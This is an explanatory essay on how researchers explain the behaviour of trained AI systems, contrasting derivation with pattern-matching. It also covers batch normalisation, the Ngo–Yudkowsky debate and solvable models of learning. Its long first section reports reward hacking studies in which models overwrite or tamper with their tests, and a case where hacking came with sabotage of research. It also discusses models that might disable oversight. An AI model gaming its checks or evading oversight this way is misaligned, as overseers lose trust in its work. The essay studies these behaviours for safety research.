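# Derivation and pattern-matching in explanations of how trained AI systems behave

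## Trained behaviour and two ways to explain it

Most AI systems today, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their behaviour from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a large mathematical function step by step until its outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the behaviour down in advance, so trained systems sometimes do things their developers neither asked for nor foresaw. Researchers then have to explain what happened, and they usually also want to predict what the system, or the next one like it, will do in untested circumstances.

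There are two broad ways to explain a trained system's behaviour, derivation and pattern-matching. In a derivation, the behaviour follows from stated premises about the training process, and the outcome is not used to choose those premises. Pattern-matching explains or predicts a case by its similarity to earlier cases, with no tested account of why the similarity should hold. The term "pattern-matching" is not a criticism, since plenty of reliable knowledge begins as a list of similar cases. It is also often the only option. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they concede that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error.

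### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, and gradient descent is the usual procedure for lowering it. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Each training step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

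θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters after step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this process is hidden, because a researcher can record every weight and gradient. The process is hard to understand because architecture, data and learning rule interact in complex ways that are hard to calculate.

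Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a varied collection, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular use through further training, typically with much less data. The boundary between the two stages is a convention; the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) observes that developers with three training stages choose which to call pretraining.

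Reinforcement learning, a common form of fine-tuning, uses scores instead of example answers. The system produces an output, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The system's policy is the probability of each action it could take in each situation. For a language model, the actions are the possible responses to a given prompt. Developers can rarely score what they care about, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as whether a program passes its tests. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task.

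Generalisation is what a system does in situations it was not trained on. Many parameter settings fit the same training data equally well, but they may produce different behaviour in other situations. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training rule to reach some of these settings rather than others.

### A model that overwrote its tests

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project advised by the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, offers an unusually clean example of reward hacking. The project team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The reward depended on tests in a function named run_tests(), which the training software called after running the model's code.

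The team had deliberately left a flaw in this arrangement. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests() function, the software ran that version instead of the original. An answer could therefore succeed by including a test that any code would pass. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't hint that the model could redefine it.

Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the flaw, or attempted to, in 0.09% of its answers. *Steering RL Training* reports that hacking took hold in every observed run between 80 and 100 training steps. On the evaluation problems, the models trained with the flaw hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14%, they gave a correct solution but still wrote their own run_tests(). The original model and a model trained on the same problems with the flaw fixed both hacked roughly 0% of the time, so a confusing prompt is unlikely to explain the hacking.

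Opinions differ on how ordinary such a flaw is. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which a model can rewrite the test function, and warns that production systems do not typically give a model this kind of access. *Steering RL Training* regards the flaw as close to mistakes that researchers could really make. Other exploits occur without anyone planting them. In *Maco-RL* (2026), developers training coding agents found that their models retrieved finished fixes from a project's stored history or copied working code from leftover build files. The developers removed those materials and began restoring protected test files before scoring, so that tampering with the tests could not affect the result.

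### Precedent and the update rule

One explanation for why Qwen3-4B started to overwrite its tests is that models rewarded by tests have cheated on them before, and this is another case. *Steering RL Training* itself drew on earlier work in which models edited the values in test cases or deleted the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying tests among the known hacks, along with exiting early with a success signal and writing code that recognises particular test inputs.

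The other explanation starts from the update rule. For each problem, the training method sampled 16 answers from the model and scored them. It then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A hack that passes gets the same score as a correct solution. On a hard problem, where most honest attempts fail, a single passing hack scores well above the average, so the update makes hacking more likely. Later batches then contain more hacks, which further updates reinforce. The starting rate was low, but not too low for this process to begin. If each training step used 256 sampled answers, a rate of 0.09% would produce about one hack or attempted hack every four steps.

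Both accounts fit the case, but they differ when a developer asks about a new one, such as a different model that is about to be trained with tests as its reward. A developer going by precedent should expect hacking, but the precedents are mixed. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning and found that their models learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models repeated games of Wordle with the solution hidden somewhere they could access. Three of them took it, while Qwen-3.6 and Kimi-K2.5 showed no hacking in the same configuration. That study observed models that were already trained, so it is only indirect evidence about what training would produce. Still, a list of past cases does not show whether the similarity that matters is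 the use of tests as the reward, the model family or the wording of the prompt.

Under the update rule, training can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* concludes that if hacks are rare enough compared with the number of answers in a whole run, the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. Such low rates are hard to measure because so many different strings of text would count as a hack.

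Reasoning from the update rule can still give wrong predictions. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs, with most of its settings using the same run_tests() flaw. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Some models that hacked more often at the start took substantially longer to reach onset, although they would be expected to reach it sooner if rare hacks grow by reinforcement. The onset also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and chance differences between repeated runs. Another prediction was more accurate. Drawing more answers per problem gives a rare hack more chances to appear, and this tended to bring the onset forward.

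Deng and colleagues had to build a simulator modelled on the update rule, and fit its constants to ten runs of a smaller model, to predict the timing. Its estimates of the median onset were off by an average of 11.3% on eight unseen training recipes for the larger model. So the rule explains the growth of the hack, but informal reasoning from the rule and the starting rate is not enough to predict when the hack will emerge.

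Either kind of explanation can therefore be right or wrong. A precedent may hold for every model trained next year, and a derivation may rest on a premise that is false of the system at hand. The two differ in what supports applying them to a new case. The argument from precedent depends on the new case being similar in whatever respect turns out to matter, while the argument from the update rule depends on particular facts about the new case, such as whether the scoring has a flaw that rewards exploitation and whether the model ever exploits it. The developer can look for some of these facts before training begins.

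### Three questions in one

The discussion so far concerns why training strengthened the overwriting. Explanations often merge this question with two others, namely how far the behaviour extends to new situations and what goal, if any, the system has.

In the evaluation, the overwriting carried over to other programming problems of the same type, but the results do not show what Qwen3-4B would do in a customer's code, where no function called run_tests() exists, or in a task that involves no code. The update rule describes how the probability of answers the model gave during training changes. The same change in the parameters also alters its answers to other prompts, in a direction that depends on the network and its inductive bias.

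Experiments have had mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt described a loophole in the checker, and two Qwen models exploited it at rates near 100%. When the researchers removed the description, the hacking almost vanished. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a model hints about how to hack and then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that the model learned to hack and at the same point began to cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When Anthropic's training framed hacking as acceptable, the model could still learn to hack, but it did not develop the wider misconduct.

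The first question has the same answer in all of these runs, which is that the models produced hacks and the hacks were rewarded. But the spread was narrow in one case and broad in another, and in the third a change of framing could remove it. An account that explains the strengthening equally well in all three cases cannot, on its own, explain why the spread differed.

The question about goals is harder still, because different goals can produce identical behaviour in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several kinds of motivation that would all earn the highest reward in training. In the case of the overwritten tests, the model might pursue reward for its own sake and overwrite the tests to get it. It might have an unrelated long-term aim and collect reward so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have no aim beyond a set of local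 habits, one of which is to write a run_tests() whenever the prompt names one.

A model of any of these kinds could write the same code during training, receive the same reward and be reinforced in the same way. Outside training, their behaviour would differ. A capable reward-seeker might look for new ways to raise its score wherever its output is scored, and a system with a long-term aim might try to disable oversight once it could. The bundle of habits might behave unremarkably without the cue. The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the fair complaint that people who observe reward hacking often do not distinguish the behaviour from the motive behind it.

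The experiment alone cannot show whether the behaviour comes from habit or from the pursuit of reward. The 14% of answers that combined a correct solution with a self-written test are consistent with both. The extra function was unnecessary, which suggests habit, but a system that pursued reward and was unsure of its solution would also have reason to add it. Under OpenAI's definition, a reward-seeking model internally represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A rate of hacking does not establish that this is happening inside the model. Even if other evidence did, it would not show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, which OpenAI's definition deliberately leaves open.

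The three questions are easily conflated in the literature. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) begin with a sound observation about strengthening, that a narrow score gives the same marks to good and bad behaviour and optimisation pushes a model towards whatever scores well. They then describe a general strategy that carries over between tasks, and finally a model that treats its evaluator as an object to manipulate. They cite experiments for these later steps and may prove right about many systems. But a narrow score does not imply either step, and the Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* showed the first behaviour but not the second.

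## What makes an explanation a derivation

### Deduction from laws

In a standard account from the philosophy of science, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the event being explained (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948, *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*). The conclusion must follow from general laws and statements of the particular conditions in which the event occurred.

Hempel and Oppenheim's "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948) gives the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops briefly before it rises. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Once the mercury warms up, it expands more than the glass does and the level climbs. The premises of this explanation include conditions, which are the thermometer's construction and the hot water around it, and laws, which describe how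 mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Anyone who accepts these premises has to accept that the mercury will drop and then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the deduction must need at least one general law. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, and they must be true. They rejected a weaker requirement, that the evidence strongly support the premises, because an explanation could then be correct for years and stop being correct when contrary evidence turned up. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

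The same argument is a prediction if someone makes it before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises could have supported a prediction. "A tyre burst" is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

The logician W. S. Jevons held that every explanation points out a resemblance, as when astronomers explain shooting stars by identifying them with pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this identification explains nothing unless we also assume laws about how friction produces heat and light. By the same reasoning, earlier cases of models cheating on tests explain why Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests only if some law connects that kind of reward with that kind of cheating. Someone who cites those cases may believe in such a law without having stated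 it.

A true generalisation is not necessarily a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's example that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why any one of them is bald. The generalisation that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, however, helps explain why a particular gas expanded. Philosophers have not agreed on what separates laws from other true generalisations, and many useful generalisations in biology and economics have exceptions or hold only within narrow limits. Most generalisations about neural networks are limited in this way, so it matters a good deal where they stop holding.

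Training also involves chance, and the 1948 paper left statistical laws aside. Hempel later accepted explanations whose premises make an event highly probable without guaranteeing it. Another possibility, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a statistical theory explains the probabilities of outcomes but not the individual outcomes. Those probabilities can then be deduced in the ordinary way. For reinforcement learning, this would mean deriving how often hacking takes hold by a given step, but not the exact step at which it takes hold in any single run.

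### The flagpole and its shadow

A deduction can meet all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements and still explain nothing. Suppose a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines explain the shadow's length. The same law also lets us deduce the pole's height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle θ, since h = s tan θ. That deduction is just as valid, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow, and not the other way round.

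The distinction matters for trained systems because researchers often reason backwards from behaviour. If overwriting the tests becomes common during training, they can infer from the update rule that answers that did so probably scored well. This is a good way to find a flaw in the scoring, but it doesn't explain the flaw, which exists because somebody wrote the scoring code that way.

Salmon also showed that a deduction can include a premise that makes no difference. In his example, all males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, so John Jones fails to get pregnant. Both premises are true and the argument is valid, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. Everyone already knows that the pills are irrelevant here, but it may take an experiment to find out which premise is irrelevant in an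 explanation of a neural network's behavior.

### Which earlier cases count?

Reasoning from cases has its own difficulty because any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is usually associated with defining probability as frequency, and Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability also face versions of it.

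Suppose a developer has records of 40 earlier training runs and is about to train a small model with a prompt that names the test function. Of the 40 runs, 20 (50%) ended in reward hacking. Of the 20 runs whose prompts named the function, 16 (80%) did. Of the 16 runs with small models, 4 (25%) did. All three rates are accurate, and the new run belongs to all three classes.

Looking only at runs that match on both counts might leave just two, one with hacking and one without, which is too few to support a prediction. Matching on further details, such as the learning rate or the difficulty of the problems, soon leaves no earlier runs at all.

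The developer could instead match only on the features that affect hacking. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which features those are, and if the features occurred together, counting past cases won't show which ones matter. Somebody has to vary them separately or have a tested theory of how they work. The reference class problem is thus closely related to Hempel and Oppenheim's point about similarity, because choosing a class already involves a belief about what produces the outcome.

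### Five checks on an explanation

These difficulties suggest five things to check in an explanation of trained behaviour.

1. The explainer states the premises, including those that seem too obvious to mention.
2. Someone has tested the premises on evidence other than the case in question.
3. The conclusion follows from the premises, by steps that run from cause to effect.
4. The reasoning could have come out otherwise, so that some possible result would have counted against it.
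5. The explainer gives the range of validity, meaning the architectures, data and training methods for which the premises hold.

The update-rule account of Qwen3-4B's overwritten tests is a fairly good derivation. Researchers can check each of its premises separately, and the account would have been cast into doubt if the model trained with the flaw fixed had hacked just as often. However, it explains only the strengthening of behaviour that was rewarded in training.

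Explanations of trained behaviour come in roughly four kinds, which differ in how they fare on these checks.

| Kind | Explicit premises | Independent tests | Valid inference | Risk of failure | Known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Yes | Necessary for each application | Yes, by proof | Only in the premises | Wherever the premises hold |
| Calculation in an approximate model | Yes | Often possible | Yes, within the model | Yes, if measurements disagree | Only if someone estimates the error |
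| Fitted law | A formula and the data behind it | Yes, on cases left out of the fit | Yes, by substitution | Yes, on new data | The range of the data |
| Analogy | Seldom | Seldom | Only with an added law | Low, as other precedents are usually available | Seldom |

A theorem gives the most certainty that a conclusion follows from its premises, but none that the premises describe a particular network. If a theorem assumes infinitely many training steps, a developer can't tell from the proof alone what happens after a thousand. An approximate model replaces the network with something simple enough to calculate. Its premises are false in detail, which strictly violates Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that premises be true. It can still be a good derivation if someone has measured how much the omitted details affect the result and found the effect to be small.

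A fitted law is a formula with constants chosen to match measurements. The best-known examples in machine learning are scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. An analogy, such as the comparison of gradient descent with biological evolution, doesn't specify which similarities matter. It may be right and may suggest a law that researchers can test.

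This ordering concerns support for the reasoning, and the kind that ranks lower on it can give the better prediction. Consider falling bodies. Galileo's law states that a body falling from rest near the earth's surface covers a distance of

d = ½ g t²

in time t, and anyone can estimate the constant g by timing falls. The formula works without any theory of gravity. A valid deduction from the false premise that a body's speed of fall is proportional to its weight gives much worse answers. A good fitted law beats a derivation from false premises when the new case lies within the range of the data and the question is only what will happen, or how much of it.

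The advantage disappears outside that range. Hempel and Oppenheim note that Newton's laws, together with the mass and radius of the earth, explain why Galileo's law holds. In Newton's theory, g equals GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, M the earth's mass and R the distance from its centre. It follows that g is about 3% smaller at a height of 100 kilometres than at the surface. Timing falls from a tower would not have revealed this, because g barely changes over that height.

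Predictions of reward hacking involve a similar trade-off. The constants that Deng and colleagues fitted for their simulator worked well on new training recipes, but they would work poorly for a different kind of flaw, where the hack might be harder to find or yield less reward.

### Batch normalisation

An explanation can look like a derivation and accompany a successful invention even though one of its premises contributes nothing. The best-documented example in machine learning is batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks train faster. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method and proposed an explanation of why it should help.

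Each layer of a neural network passes numbers called activations to the next. During training every layer changes, so the distribution of inputs to later layers keeps shifting. Ioffe and Szegedy named this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows learning because each layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it. In networks that use certain older activation functions, the shift can also push activations into regions where the gradient is close to zero and the parameters barely change.

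Their remedy was to standardise the activations. Training proceeds in mini-batches, small groups of examples that the network handles together. For a given activation with values x in a mini-batch, the method computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ x̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activation over the mini-batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which can rescale or shift the result, or even undo the normalisation if that works best. For example, if an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, its mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

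Ioffe and Szegedy applied batch normalisation to a leading image classifier and matched its original accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. Their explanation for the speedup had weaker support. They acknowledged that fixing the mean and variance of each activation leaves the joint distribution free to change, and they wrote only that they "expect" normalised inputs to speed up training. They also listed other benefits of the method, including gradients that depend less on the scale of the parameters. Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation can't show which of these effects matters, because the method produces them all at once.

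The caution soon disappeared. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) described internal covariate shift as an important problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had identified, credited batch normalisation's gains to solving it, and proposed a new method to address it. In 2018, according to *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that nobody had rigorously shown covariate shift to be the reason for the technique's performance. A speculation had become accepted in the literature as an explanation, partly because the method it came with was successful.

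The speculation was at least testable. If batch normalisation works by keeping the distributions of activations stable, then making them unstable again should remove most of the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, using VGG, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. They trained one version without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added after each normalisation layer. The noise shifted and rescaled the activations, and its distribution changed at every training step.

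The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain network, which had no normalisation. Yet its activations were less stable than the plain network's. At least in this setting, the experiment rules out the idea that batch normalisation helps by making the distributions stable. The same amount of noise was enough to stop the plain network from training at all, so instability may still harm a network without normalisation.

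One could reply that the mean and variance of activations are the wrong measure of shift. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried another, based on how much each layer's task changes when the layers before it change. They computed a layer's gradient G before an update to the earlier layers and its gradient G′ afterwards, and took the size of the difference:

shift = ‖G − G′‖

If a layer's gradient differs little before and after the other layers move, the layer's planned step still makes sense. Networks with batch normalisation often had a larger shift by this measure. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network with only linear layers, which had almost no shift without batch normalisation. Adding batch normalisation made the two gradients almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

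Judged by the five checks, the original account had explicit premises and a result that could count against it. But other researchers treated it as established before anyone had tested the causal premise separately. The prediction that normalisation would speed up training came true, but this did not reveal the problem, since many other accounts of the method would have led to the same prediction. It took an experiment to show that the reduction of covariate shift, like John Jones's birth control pills, was irrelevant to the outcome it was supposed to explain.

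Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation helps training by making the loss smoother. When the loss is rough, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the slope a short distance away, so training has to take small steps. With batch normalisation, the gradient changed much less along the direction of the step, by close to two orders of magnitude early in training. They also proved a version of the smoothing result under stated conditions. Networks with other normalisation schemes trained about as well and showed similar smoothing, even though their activations shifted more than those of networks without normalisation.

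These comparisons are good evidence against covariate shift but support smoothness less directly. Smoothness and fast training went together in every case, so a stricter test would remove the smoothing and keep the normalisation, as the noise experiment did with stability. There was also another explanation at the time. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* proposes that the benefit comes at least partly from separating a weight vector's length from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. Weight normalisation, a different technique that makes the same separation, speeds up training in a similar way.

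### Does a deep theory have to predict in advance?

With batch normalisation, researchers could build the network that the explanation ruled out and see how it trained. Explanations of how future AI systems will behave are harder to test, because the systems don't exist yet. In 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed over how much trust such an explanation deserves.

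Their example was expected utility theory, which describes choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each outcome a number called its utility, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given an action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained until it could solve many novel problems would tend to plan in roughly this way, weighing outcomes by how much it valued them and how likely they were. This was partly why he was pessimistic about such systems. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made.

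Yudkowsky answered that the predictions of expected utility theory seldom look new, because people have usually made shallower versions of them already. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, so it doesn't count as an advance prediction, but it still supports evolutionary psychology, because if people hadn't evolved, they might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. In the same way, he counted it as evidence for expected utility that people want some things more than others, judge some events more likely than others, and act on both.

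Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he worried that people have often overestimated how strongly the facts support an elegant theory, and he thought that predictions which can fail are the most reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky objected that a theory seems to fit everything only if someone derives its consequences incorrectly. Ngo replied that this was the point in dispute, because an outsider could not tell whether Yudkowsky had derived his conclusions about AI correctly.

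Yudkowsky also argued that there was little alternative. He counted only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and people already knew a great deal about how both had turned out. One could either reason carefully from them or rely on some unstated theory. He agreed that the lack of advance predictions should lower his confidence, and said he would speak quite differently if the subject were thermodynamics. Ngo thought the small number of examples made it more troubling that the theory had produced no successful predictions about them.

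The disagreement was partly about how much confidence to withhold, since Yudkowsky also gave advance predictions some weight. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as some evidence for a rival view because the person who held it had made something like an advance prediction. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any in particular and said he usually couldn't predict such things from his model. They also had trouble finding a test of his view. Ngo suggested that AI systems might write well-reviewed scientific papers, but Yudkowsky had little faith in peer review, so such papers would not have counted against his view.

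John Wentworth, another researcher, offered a more concrete prediction in the comments on the first conversation. A bacterium needs several resources, such as energy, amino acids and the fats in its membrane, and it can often convert one substance into another and back. Wentworth argued that if the bacterium uses its resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products. He made this prediction without knowing of any experimental results on the question.

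A small example shows how the prediction excludes something. Suppose that a cell can turn substance A into B for free, but has to spend a unit of energy E to turn B back into A. If both reactions run at the same time, the rule requires

v(A) ≤ v(B) and v(B) + v(E) ≤ v(A)

where v is the value of each substance. Adding the two inequalities gives v(E) ≤ 0, which means that energy is worth nothing to the cell. A cell for which energy is valuable should therefore shut down one of the two reactions. Wentworth expected exceptions in networks that carry signals, where cells sometimes burn energy to respond quickly or to hold a concentration steady. A further version of the prediction concerned stored resources such as fat, whose value should be a weighted sum of their values in the environments the organism might meet later.

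Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, the cell was probably doing something useful that biologists did not yet understand. Another commenter objected that this left no way to refute the theory, since a failed prediction would lead only to a search for a hidden function. Wentworth replied that the search was itself a test, because if biologists found nothing new, that would be very strong evidence against expected utility theory.

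The reply answers the objection in principle, but in practice it is hard to show that a cell's wasteful reaction has no hidden function, and a defender of the theory can always ask for a longer search. The prediction would be stronger if it specified which functions to look for and when to give up. Physicists also look for a hidden energy source when someone claims to have built a perpetual motion machine, but they have a vast record of successful tests to justify doing so.

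Yudkowsky later argued that Ngo had asked the wrong question. A follow-up discussion, Shah and Yudkowsky, reproduces his comment that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of idea. Newton's theory makes claims about the world, and people came to trust it because it led astronomers to Neptune. Probability theory is closer to arithmetic, which we don't judge by whether it leads to discoveries like that. For a theory of this kind, he wrote, the proper question is how we know that a particular thing in the world comes close to the abstraction.

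Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. Expected utility is well defined in limited artificial settings, but he doubted that Yudkowsky's broader notion of a system that plans towards outcomes was precise enough to predict anything. He wanted advance predictions mainly to tell a precise abstraction from an evocative metaphor. There is little risk of confusing the two with calculus and mechanics, because their application is so clearly defined. But people who apply evolution to culture can easily believe they are deriving a conclusion when they are drawing a comparison.

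Both positions are partly right. A derivation can come after the event if its premises are explicit and researchers have tested them elsewhere, because anyone can then check that nobody chose them to fit the outcome. Newton's explanation of Galileo's law is no weaker for having come later. When the premises are vague, or exist mainly in one person's intuitions, outsiders can't check this, and a risky prediction is the best substitute. Yudkowsky's question still has to be answered for each application. Even a complete success with bacteria would show only that natural selection produces cells that use their resources efficiently. The claim that gradient descent produces networks that weigh outcomes in the same way is a separate premise, and it needs evidence from trained networks.

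## Solved and tested models of how networks learn

Gradient descent is easier to study than the hypothetical agents that Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about, because researchers can train a network and measure what happens. For a few very simple networks, called solvable models, they can calculate the whole course of training from the data and the starting weights. How much researchers can learn about larger networks from these models depends on how well the results hold without the simplifications.

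### Learning one pattern at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found exact solutions for how deep linear networks learn. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, whereas ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers. Two linear layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, since the product of two matrices is another matrix. But they learn differently, because gradient descent adjusts both matrices and the effect of changing one depends on the other.

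The network learns the correlation between inputs and outputs in the training data. Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to split this correlation into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, which differ in many properties, and a weak one might separate robins from canaries.

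For a single pattern, let p be the weight in the first layer and q the weight in the second. The network's current version of the pattern is their product, a = pq, and the loss is ½(s − pq)². With small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the product follows

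da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When a is close to zero, growth is slow, because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's tiny weight as a factor. As both weights grow they speed each other up, until a approaches s and there is little error left to correct. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

Here a₀ is the starting value of a. If a₀ is 0.01, the network learns half of a pattern of strength 4 in 0.75 units of time and half of a pattern of strength 1 in 2.30. At time 0.75, it has learned about 4% of the weaker pattern. By time 1.5, it has learned over 99% of the stronger pattern and 17% of the weaker one. The network therefore learns stronger patterns first, and when the strengths are far apart, the loss falls in steps with flat stretches between them.

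The two-layer network learns strong patterns first because its layers multiply. A one-layer network trained on the same data does not learn in this order. Its equation is da/dt = s − a, where s is a pattern's strength and a is how much of it the network has learned. If it starts from zero, it reaches half of every pattern at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the value of s.

The calculation assumes a small learning rate and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. It also assumes small starting weights that already line up with the patterns in the data, so that the patterns don't interfere with one another. Ordinary networks don't start that way, because developers set the first weights at random. Saxe and colleagues therefore simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, on 32 inputs whose 1,000 features had a tree-like structure. The calculated curves reasonably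 approximated the simulated ones, and also those of a network with a nonlinear function (tanh) between its layers. The researchers warned that the match with nonlinear networks was likely to depend on the problem.

### Do larger networks learn in the same order?

Nonlinear networks often learn simple functions first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could explain most of a nonlinear network's early progress. The network learned more complex functions later.

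Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, looked for a similar order in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Some regularities in text involve only pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words), and others depend on three or more together. They made artificial copies of a text collection that kept only the regularities among up to a chosen number of tokens. They then trained a transformer on the real text and tested it on the copies.

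For about the first 20 passes through the data, the transformer's loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the copies with only low-order regularities but was still improving on those with high-order regularities. The transformer's early ability thus came from relationships among few tokens. Rende and colleagues also cite a finding that Pythia, a family of language models, learned the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs.

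A more controlled experiment used artificial data with interactions among up to four tokens and a simplified three-layer transformer. The loss plateaued at the lowest value that a model limited to interactions between pairs of tokens could reach, then again at the lowest value for interactions among up to three. The last layer changed first and the earlier layers followed. Part of this sequence can be derived for a two-layer version. The gradient of the earlier layer contains that layer's own weights as a factor, so it starts at zero if those weights do. The later layer can start learning immediately because a direct connection feeds it the tokens.

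This order does not hold when a task has no simple part to learn first. In a parity task, for example, the answer is 1 if an odd number of, say, three particular bits are 1. If the bits are random, knowing one or two of the three does not help you predict the answer. Every input has zero correlation with the output, so all the pattern strengths in Saxe and colleagues' calculation are zero and a linear network would never learn the task. Nonlinear networks do learn it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which they learned it suddenly, after gradual internal progress that did not show in the loss curve. It also reports that transformers are so strongly biased toward simple functions that researchers can construct data sets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy examples.

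A network may never learn a complex feature if a simpler one predicts the answer just as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) studied data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the complex ones made no difference, so the networks had relied on the simple feature alone. This held across several architectures and training methods. A plausible reason is that learning the simple feature had already removed the errors that would have driven the networks to learn the others.

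The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the bits needed to specify a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to specify and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits to specify and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The better rule takes 1,000 more bits to specify but 0.4 fewer bits per example to correct, so it gives the shorter description once there are more than 2,500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved between features in the order this trade-off predicts.

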